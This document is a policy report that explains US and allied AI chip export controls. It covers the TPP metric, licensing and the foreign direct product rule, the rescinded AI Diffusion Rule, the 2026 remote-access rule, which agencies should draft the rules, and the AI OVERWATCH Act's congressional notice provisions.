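# Who should write and enforce AI export controls: how agencies, allies and firms divide the work

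## What AI export controls cover and what work they require

Export controls are laws that restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it. AI export controls cover the chips that train and run advanced AI models, the servers that house those chips, and the machines that make the chips. The United States has the most far-reaching set. Its Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the executive branch permanent power to control goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws, and the European Union has a common export-control regulation for all its member states.

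BIS issued the core of the current US controls, aimed mainly at China, on 7 October 2022. A year later it tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2026 it created a way to sell Nvidia's H200, a strong AI chip, to China, and in November 2026 it turned to the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

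### The controlled goods

The EAR's Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled good a code. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain the chips. In 2023 BIS added a ".z" paragraph to nine other entries so that the AI controls still apply to an AI server classified as, say, encryption equipment. BIS calls all of these goods advanced computing items.

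Chipmaking machines fall mainly under entries 3B001 and 3B002. A summary on the legal site Mondaq (2023) lists tools that deposit, etch, anneal and clean the layers on a silicon wafer, lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light, and equipment that inspects the masks that carry those patterns.

Related software and technical knowledge also have entries, and a company can export knowledge without shipping anything. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists phone calls, conference presentations, training sessions and factory tours among the ways this can happen. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the EAR treats like a shipment abroad.

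The list also briefly included the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers set in training. BIS added them in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the entry in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number that separates AI chips from ordinary ones. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the definition:

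TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the larger number being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest that any of them gives, and if it has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

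For the H200, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16 bits. The two calculations are

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and 989 × 16 = 15,824,

so the chip's TPP is 15,832.

NVIDIA's H200 datasheet lists 1,979 for 16-bit work, twice the SemiAnalysis figure, because NVIDIA assumes there that the chip can skip over zeros in the data. BIS counts only "dense" performance, without that shortcut. Multiplying the datasheet figure by 16 gives a TPP of 31,664, which would wrongly make the H200 ineligible for individual consideration for sale to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits that consideration to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it names the H200 as one of them.

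A chip falls under the entry's main paragraph, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic silicon in square millimetres. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The think tank Institute for Progress puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which is consistent with a comparison to 1,600 instead.

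BIS introduced the density test in October 2023 to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the same performance were spread over 400 square millimetres, the density would drop to 5.0 and the chip would fall into the lower tier, 3A090.b. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming, stay outside both tiers unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

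Regulators also add up the TPP of many chips. This aggregate TPP is 126,656 for a server with eight H200s.

### Licences, and US law outside the United States

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. For AI chips, the application must include a purchase order and the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP), and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, which lets an exporter proceed without applying if it meets the conditions.

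BIS also announces in advance how it will review each kind of licence application. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a licence under a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review creates neither expectation. The approach can depend on the route the goods take. An H200 exported to China from the United States gets case-by-case review if the seller certifies that a list of conditions is met, but the same chip shipped to China from a warehouse in a third country faces a presumption of denial.

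That second shipment is a reexport, a movement of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. The EAR covers reexports, as well as transfers within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. US-origin goods remain under the EAR wherever they go. Foreign-made goods can fall under it in two ways. The first is the de minimis rule, which covers a foreign product if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is usually a quarter, though BIS has set it at zero for some sensitive items.

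The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can apply to goods that contain nothing American. BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Advanced chip plants everywhere use some American tools or design software, so in practice nearly every advanced AI chip meets the condition.

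The rule applies only to certain destinations and customers. It first covered China and Macau, and since October 2023 it has also covered any company, wherever it operates, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China). The rule also depends on what the seller knows about where the goods will end up. The EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Even so, much of the reach of US law abroad depends on information held by private companies.

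BIS claims especially broad authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines. Under the December 2024 rules, some of these machines come under US authority if they contain even one US-origin chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that they do. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules affect virtually every such machine in the world.

### One server, from design to rented computing time

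Consider a server with eight H200 chips, on its way to a data centre in Singapore.

Nvidia designs the chip in California and sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Sending the files is an export of technology, over which the United States has ordinary territorial authority. Nvidia has the relevant information at this step because it knows what the chip can do and writes the datasheet.

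TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan. Taiwan's government has authority over the plant and over exports from the island, and the United States claims authority over the chip under the foreign direct product rule. TSMC knows who placed the order, which manufacturing process it used and how large the chip is, and BIS makes use of that by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption holds unless a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance, or the finished product has too few transistors to be a controlled chip (the basic limit is 30 billion). To estimate the count, the foundry can multiply the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. The presumption is correct for the H200, but it matters when an unfamiliar design firm's datasheet understates a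 chip's performance.

A server maker, which may also be in Taiwan, mounts the eight chips in a machine with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. The chips remain under the EAR inside the foreign-made server (The National Law Review, 2026), so the United States and Taiwan both have authority over the shipment. The server maker knows the buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers. Nvidia may know little about the buyer beyond what the server maker tells it.

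The server then arrives in Singapore. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has required a licence for this step too, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. BIS repeated in May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for such chips even in Singapore, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But only Singapore's government can send officers into the data centre against the owner's wishes. The data centre's operator knows whether the servers are still in their racks.

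Finally, a customer rents time on the server over the internet, and nothing physical moves. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies in China that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared for several years to be free to rent them this way. Data centres opened in Southeast Asia to serve them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives such companies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is about 758 H200s or 95 of these servers. The operator knows who holds the account and who pays, but it may not know who is behind a reseller or a newly formed company. Singapore has authority over the operator, and the United States claims authority over the chips. If the customer's government is China's, it has strong reasons to want the rental to go ahead.

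### The seven jobs

Governments and companies have to do seven kinds of work to control a server like this one. Someone writes the rules, including the TPP thresholds and the list of destinations. Someone lists companies that should receive controlled goods only under licence or not at all. The main US list is the Entity List. Someone decides licence applications. Someone persuades allied governments to adopt matching controls, because otherwise their companies may backfill, meaning supply what American companies cannot. Sellers check who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for. Officials inspect sites abroad to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. Someone investigates and punishes violations, including diversion, which is passing goods to an unauthorised buyer or use.

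The table shows who does each job now.

| Job | United States | Netherlands | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | BIS, with other departments and the White House | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in addition to EU rules | Cabinet and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Parliament and Council pass the regulation; Commission updates the list of goods |
| Listing companies | End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce | No general public list; officials can notify an exporter that a sale needs a licence | METI, through its Foreign End User List | No general export blacklist; Council names companies in sanctions |
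| Deciding licences | BIS, with State, Defense and Energy | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with a customs office that handles applications | METI | Member states |
| Aligning allies | State, Commerce and the White House | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | METI and the Foreign Ministry | Commission and member states |
| Checking customers | Exporters, foundries, data centres | Exporters | Exporters | Exporters |
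| Inspecting sites | BIS officers, abroad with the host's consent | Customs, at home | METI, at home | Member states |
| Punishing violations | BIS for civil penalties; Justice Department for crimes | Customs investigators and public prosecutors | METI for export bans; police and prosecutors for crimes | Member states |

The EU regulation applies directly in the Netherlands and contains the common list of controlled goods. The Dutch government decides on licences and may add national controls, as it has for lithography machines. An exporter of chipmaking equipment in Veldhoven, where the lithography company ASML has its headquarters, therefore deals with Dutch officials about a largely European list, and may also deal with BIS if American law covers the machine.

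Governments sometimes reduce that overlap. In October 2023 BIS removed the de minimis share for certain lithography machines, but not for those from countries with an equivalent control. In September 2024 BIS issued *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) to align its controls on some semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items with those of partner governments.

### Five tests for an assignment

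Each of these jobs could be assigned to a different body, and five tests help compare the candidates. One is whether the body already has the information the job depends on or can easily get it. The foundry has the wafer order and the data centre has the customer's account, but an official in Washington has neither until someone reports them.

Companies and governments may also lack the incentive to enforce controls. A company that acts on doubts about a customer loses a sale, and a government that hosts a growing data-centre industry may prefer not to investigate closely. Legal reach is the power to demand records, stop a shipment, enter a building or impose a fine. BIS can forbid a transfer in Singapore without having the right to enter a building there.

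Speed matters because buyers react to rules before they take effect. When companies asked for longer notice of the October 2022 controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Accountability means that people outside a body can see its decisions, contest them and get them corrected. This is harder in the American system because BIS must by law withhold much of its licensing information unless it finds that release is in the national interest. There is a limited exception for requests from the responsible committees of Congress. The restriction protects companies' commercial secrets but leaves outsiders with little evidence of whether BIS decides licences well.

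## How Commerce, other departments and the White House write the rules

The President has the power to restrict US exports, and presidents have long delegated most of it to the Commerce Department. An executive order under the Export Administration Act of 1969 (reproduced on govinfo) gave the Secretary of Commerce most of the powers in that law. The President kept a few and gave the Secretary of State the job of seeking other countries' cooperation against terrorism. Under ECRA, Commerce still acts for the President, with advice from other departments.

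### What the statute requires

ECRA's main instructions are in section 4813 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Commerce must keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US national security and foreign policy, and must prohibit unauthorised exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The Secretary must act "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and with the heads of other agencies "as appropriate", but doesn't need their agreement, so none of these departments has a legal veto.

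Section 4814 of the U.S. Code, *Administration of export controls*, requires the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, again with other agency heads "as appropriate". Treasury is on neither list, so it has no named part in writing export controls, although Section 4825 calls for coordination with its sanctions powers.

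ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules. The exemption, in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers section 553 of title 5, which normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and explain its final choices. It also covers sections 701 to 706 of title 5, which normally let people harmed by a rule ask a federal court to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. BIS often invites comments anyway, but it doesn't have to, and a company can't use the ordinary route to court if BIS ignores its comments.

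Companies can still challenge BIS in some narrower ways. Section 4821 has an exception for penalty cases, so BIS must give a company a formal hearing before fining it. Courts will also consider a claim that BIS acted wholly outside its statute, though this is hard to prove. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, and declined to block the listing.

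The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* requires the President to notify the responsible congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but the President doesn't need their approval.

### From proposal to publication

Anyone in the executive branch can propose a rule. Proposals sometimes come from allied governments that have agreed on a common list, or from the President. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and about five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security published a final rule that changed its licence policy to match.

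Staff in BIS's Regulatory Policy Division normally draft the text. The work is fiddly because each amendment has to fit a long rulebook full of cross-references. BIS then circulates the draft to other departments. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, runs the formal review and announces on its website that a rule is pending.

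At this stage, departments have in practice the veto that ECRA doesn't give them. On 26 February 2026 the office posted a Commerce draft rule on worldwide AI chip exports, and on 13 March Commerce withdrew it. A former official said the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A Cabinet department that objects strongly enough can stop a rule this way, and the public may never learn which department objected.

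If the draft clears review, a senior Commerce official, usually the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, signs it. The rule then appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS often publishes its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect at once and are open to public comment afterwards. Mondaq's *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses Exporting Advanced Technology* (2025) gives the October 2022 chip controls and the 2019 listing of Huawei's affiliates as examples.

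### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Commerce and the White House agreed on the rule and produced it together. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, helped shape it, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan made the public case for it.

The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, could expect refusal. BIS capped each country in the large group in between at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H200s. A government in this group could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

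Chips could reach middle-tier countries outside the caps in two ways. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could also get approved status for their data centres if they kept most of their computing power at home or in allied countries. An American company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

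BIS also controlled model weights for the first time, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless their developers publish the weights. It aimed to keep the most capable models out of data centres where someone could steal them.

Companies that would sell the chips and governments that would get fewer of them objected to the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued the limits could push some countries to buy Chinese technology instead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market, and thought the rule would damage relations with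 dozens of countries.

Nvidia also attacked the process. Its vice-president Ned Finkle wrote in January 2025 that officials had "drafted in secret" a rule of more than 200 pages. The criticism has some merit. The usual reason for skipping prior comment is that buyers will stockpile if they see a control coming, but BIS gave everyone four months' notice anyway by not requiring compliance until 15 May. Most of the countries under caps were friendly, so BIS could have publicly asked for their views before setting the tiers, with little risk to security.

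On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised a replacement. The change of president may well have ended the rule under any process, but the replacement then took eighteen months. By July 2025 the White House and Commerce were debating whether to write one, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

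Under the draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026, foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, Commerce considered requiring foreign investment in US data centres or security guarantees. Commerce called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", but its own draft would also have required US approval for chips going anywhere in the world, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*.

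In the meantime, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the rulebook unenforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied, because some repeated older BIS guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the provision that extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips from certain destinations and customers to every destination.

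### The remote-access rule

The document that ended the Diffusion Rule also created its successor, an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". BIS announced it on 15 November 2026, days after a public scandal broke over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

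The rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It counts only the computing power open to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than the threshold. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H200s from an operator in Malaysia. That is about 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold. If the developer rents 100 more at a second site that shares work with the first, BIS treats the sites as linked data centres and counts them as one. The total is then about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence.

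The threshold is stricter than the earlier Diffusion Rule's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much without a licence.

Several other provisions widen the scope:

- The rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run.
- It covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company inside them.
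- It covers anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and a later change of use can trigger it.
- Data centres that already provided this much computing power to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue.

The rule makes an exception for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, software that ranks products or videos for users. The operator can't use that computing power for a system that generates new content. The rule also requires sellers to make new checks on their customers, and it requires licences for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

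The rule went out in Kessler's name, but BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted and directed it. The National Security Council is the President's forum for security policy, and its staff work in the White House. Christopher Padilla, a former Under Secretary of Commerce, called this distancing by BIS unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination between departments had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

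Two days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen," he said on CNBC, according to The Times of Israel's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*. Commerce did have the legal authority, but if the press release is accurate, it no longer controlled the drafting. Treasury and White House staff are unlikely to have written 132 pages in the few days after the scandal broke. It is more likely that a draft already existed and the scandal removed the obstacle to issuing it.

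The Secretary of Commerce can extend the five-country licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS, part of Commerce, will handle licence applications and answer companies' questions.

### The disputed legal basis

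BIS can regulate exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. It advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that view, nobody exports anything to a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, because the company never receives a chip.

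The new rule mostly avoids contradicting this advice by applying the licence requirement to the chips. The legal basis is strongest when someone ships chips to a data centre knowing how they will be used there, because that shipment is clearly an export or reexport, BIS has long restricted goods by end use, and ECRA requires the Secretary to keep a list of dangerous end uses.

BIS's legal case is weaker for chips that are already in place. If an operator begins renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation. The EAR does treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer. But the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner, and the only change is the rental, which BIS used to say it didn't regulate. BIS could reply that its old advice was about what the customer receives, whereas the new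 control is about what the holder of American technology may do with it. Both readings are arguable, and much depends on how broadly a court would let BIS interpret "transfer".

The legal basis for the 90-day demand on existing data centres is even less clear. WilmerHale couldn't find the specific prohibition that such a licence would lift, and the rule doesn't define the "significant" computing power that triggers the demand, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Operators who don't get a licence "face future export restrictions", in the wording that Morrison Foerster quotes. That may be the real sanction, since BIS can refuse an operator its next shipment of chips without proving that the earlier rentals were illegal.

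BIS also reinterpreted an existing control. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a licence to export AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China or another covered country. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS claims that this always included chips shipped to someone else's data centre if such a company bought them or used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's view that companies that broke the requirement should disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". BIS could now treat a data-centre company's old contracts as violations even if the company relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice.

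Congress could have settled the point by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The bill had some support from both parties but hasn't become law. BIS lobbied for it, WilmerHale notes, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The lobbying and the lack of a law make BIS's position awkward, but they don't prove that the rule is unlawful, because an agency can reasonably ask for explicit power while believing that it already has some.

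A quick ruling is unlikely because ECRA bars ordinary judicial review. A challenger would have to show that BIS had gone entirely beyond its statute, or wait to contest a penalty. Most companies will probably comply first and object in their comments, although the comment period closes only four weeks before existing data centres need their licences.

### Who should hold the pen

Commerce's advantage is information. BIS sees licence applications from across the industry, employs engineers who classify chips, and administers the regulations that any new rule has to amend. That advantage has shrunk as staff have left. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a CBS News report in which former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, left over 18 months. BIS has asked Congress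 for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 91.5%, but Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds that the request is justified mainly by enforcement.

The main objection to Commerce writing the rules is that it also promotes American exports. To separate the two functions, the government moved export licensing and enforcement out of Commerce's International Trade Administration in 1987 and into a new body that later became BIS, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Industry and Security*. But both bodies still answered to the same Secretary. The withdrawn 2026 draft shows how the functions can mix, since investing in American data centres might have helped a foreign buyer get chips. The New York Times has reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China.

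But the same department issued the October 2022 controls and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, over the industry's complaints. Commerce's trade mission can't explain both records. The choice of Secretary and the President's wishes seem to matter more. On the day the remote-access rule went on public display, Trump said that selling chips other than the most advanced ones was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Another department would still answer to him, so having it draft the rules wouldn't by itself remove the commercial motive.

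Commerce does well on accountability, at least formally, because Congress knows which official to question. Democratic lawmakers have demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia, and he has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December 2026, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

Treasury has lawyers who know how to trace ownership, because its sanctions office blocks companies that blacklisted people own, but it knows much less about chips. It also faces commercial pressure, since Bessent led trade talks with China through 2025 and export controls are an obvious thing to bargain with. The remote-access rule is the best evidence of how Treasury and the National Security Council draft rules. They closed a gap that Commerce had left open, despite resistance, but they left "remote access" undefined and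 the 90-day demand without a clear legal basis. Drafting outside BIS may explain those flaws, though BIS's own rules have needed corrections too.

The larger problem is that no one is clearly accountable for the rule's text. A company that doesn't understand the rule must ask BIS, which has publicly attributed the rule to others. Congress can question Treasury, but the National Security Adviser does not need Senate confirmation and by custom rarely testifies. The National Security Council is better suited to settling disputes between departments than to writing regulations that someone else must interpret for years.

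Defense knows most about military uses and has no exports to promote. As sole drafter it would tend to control too much, because lost sales and offended allies affect it little. State knows the allies and already writes the separate rules for arms exports. Satellites provide a useful test of its record. In 1998, after inquiries into American companies' help for Chinese rocket makers, Congress moved commercial satellites from Commerce's list to State's much stricter one. A European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, then sold satellites without controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American manufacturers blamed the change for lost business, though how much it cost them is disputed. Congress relented, and most commercial satellites went back to Commerce in 2014.

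The most sweeping alternative is a single licensing agency for both arms and dual-use goods. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, proposed one on behalf of the Obama administration in April 2010, along with a single control list. He acknowledged that the divided system was meant to let Defense's security concerns check Commerce's economic ones, but argued that in practice it left companies and officials confused about who decided what.

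Defenders of the divided system replied that the confusion was worth tolerating, because one department may catch a danger that another has missed, and specialists lose touch when they leave the department that trained them. The merger also needed an act of Congress, which would have required several committees to give up authority over their part of the system, and Congress never passed one. The administration instead used its existing authority to move many less sensitive military parts from State's list to Commerce's, starting in 2013. When Congress wrote ECRA in 2018, it kept Commerce in charge and the other departments as advisers.

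In 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, revived the idea by recommending a single economic statecraft body that would include BIS and Treasury's sanctions office. Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim proposed a smaller change in June 2026. Their bill would leave BIS in Commerce and give it new technical advisory committees, whose members would sign non-disclosure agreements and rotate every three years (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

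A single agency would help with the confusion Gates described, and it would separate export controls from trade promotion. It would have done less to settle the 2026 disagreement among Cabinet members over how hard to press China and Nvidia, because its director would have dealt with the same Treasury Secretary and President. A merger would also take staff away from rule-writing for a year or more, and BIS is short of experts.

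For AI chips, the stronger case is for BIS to keep drafting the rules and for the National Security Council to settle disagreements by a fixed date, with each department's position on record. That would have forced a decision on the March 2026 draft instead of leaving the rental route open until a scandal led to its closure.

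## What Congress should fix in law

ECRA sets no performance threshold for AI chips, so an administration can easily reverse the policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fall just below BIS's limits. It allowed the sales again in July, and in December it decided to allow the far stronger H200 too, all without a vote in Congress.

Congress could prevent such reversals by writing a control into statute. The control would then last until Congress changed it, and voters would know who had supported it. A President could not relax it to get a trade deal, which is the main attraction for supporters of the current bills, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times.

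Controls written into law take longer to adopt and change. BIS wrote the H200 decision into its rules within weeks. Members of Congress who disagreed introduced a bill in December 2025, and a year later it still wasn't law. BIS can correct a badly chosen threshold by publishing an amendment, as it did in October 2023 when it added the performance density test. Congress would have to pass another bill, and it has few staff who can judge where to set a threshold.

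Congress can ban some exports outright, require a procedure for others, and leave the technical details to BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which was close to passing in early December 2026, does all three.

### The chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on 18 December 2025. His revised version, filed in June 2026, sorts data-centre chips into two groups (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

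| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for countries of concern | Possible, after notice to Congress | Commerce must refuse |
| Processing thresholds | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 |
| Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Same thresholds | The lower thresholds for covered chips apply |
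| Memory threshold | 1,400 gigabytes per second, with similar tests for links between chips | None |
| Example | H200 | Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, one generation newer |

The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country in Group D:5 that the Secretary of State designates. Companies elsewhere are also covered if their parent company is in one of these countries.

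Most of the bill's numbers come from BIS, including the 21,000 threshold, which BIS set in its January 2026 rule on the H200. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 19.4, just under the bill's limit of 21. Congress would in effect be writing BIS's January threshold into law so that a later Secretary couldn't raise it.

The lower thresholds for new chips are meant to stop manufacturers from designing products to fit just under the limit. Oddly, Commerce could still license the H200 but would have to refuse a chip launched in 2027 with less than a third of its processing power. The thresholds also leave a gap, although Khawam (2026) concludes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that companies could not design future chips around the rules. The restricted group has no memory test, so a new chip with a TPP just below 2,400, a density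 below 3.2 and very fast memory would be a covered chip that Commerce could license. It could be quite useful for running AI models, which often depends more on memory speed than on raw processing power.

BIS could not change these definitions until 24 months after the government sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It would then need a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, the interdepartmental body that handles disputed licences, and would have to consult the two congressional committees 30 days before making a change. These limits apply to the definitions "for purposes of this section", so BIS could apparently still use its ordinary powers to control weaker chips, and in practice the bill would restrict loosening much more than tightening.

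One clause does loosen controls, by exempting approved American cloud companies from certain licence requirements when they install their own chips outside the D:5 countries, Hong Kong and Macau. The clause predates the November remote-access rule, which has no exception for American operators. If the clause survives unchanged, lawyers will have to work out whether it overrides part of that rule.

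### The notice to Congress

Commerce would have to send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips. The committees would learn the buyer, the quantity and the conditions.

Commerce would also have to certify several things:

- The licence has enforceable safeguards to keep the buyer from supporting a hostile country's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and the government has no information that the buyer does so.
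- The sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or harm the defence industry.
- It won't erode the American lead in total computing power, or harm national security.

The first certification would be hard to make for some of the most likely buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that Mast released on 19 November. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 sales to China.

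Under the bill, the committees would have seen those applications before Commerce approved them, and a named official would have had to make each certification. This would have improved accountability, because ECRA keeps so much licensing information confidential. It also looks workable, since the approvals went to only about two dozen companies. But the committees would have to check the certifications themselves, because ECRA's bar on ordinary court review would presumably apply to them.

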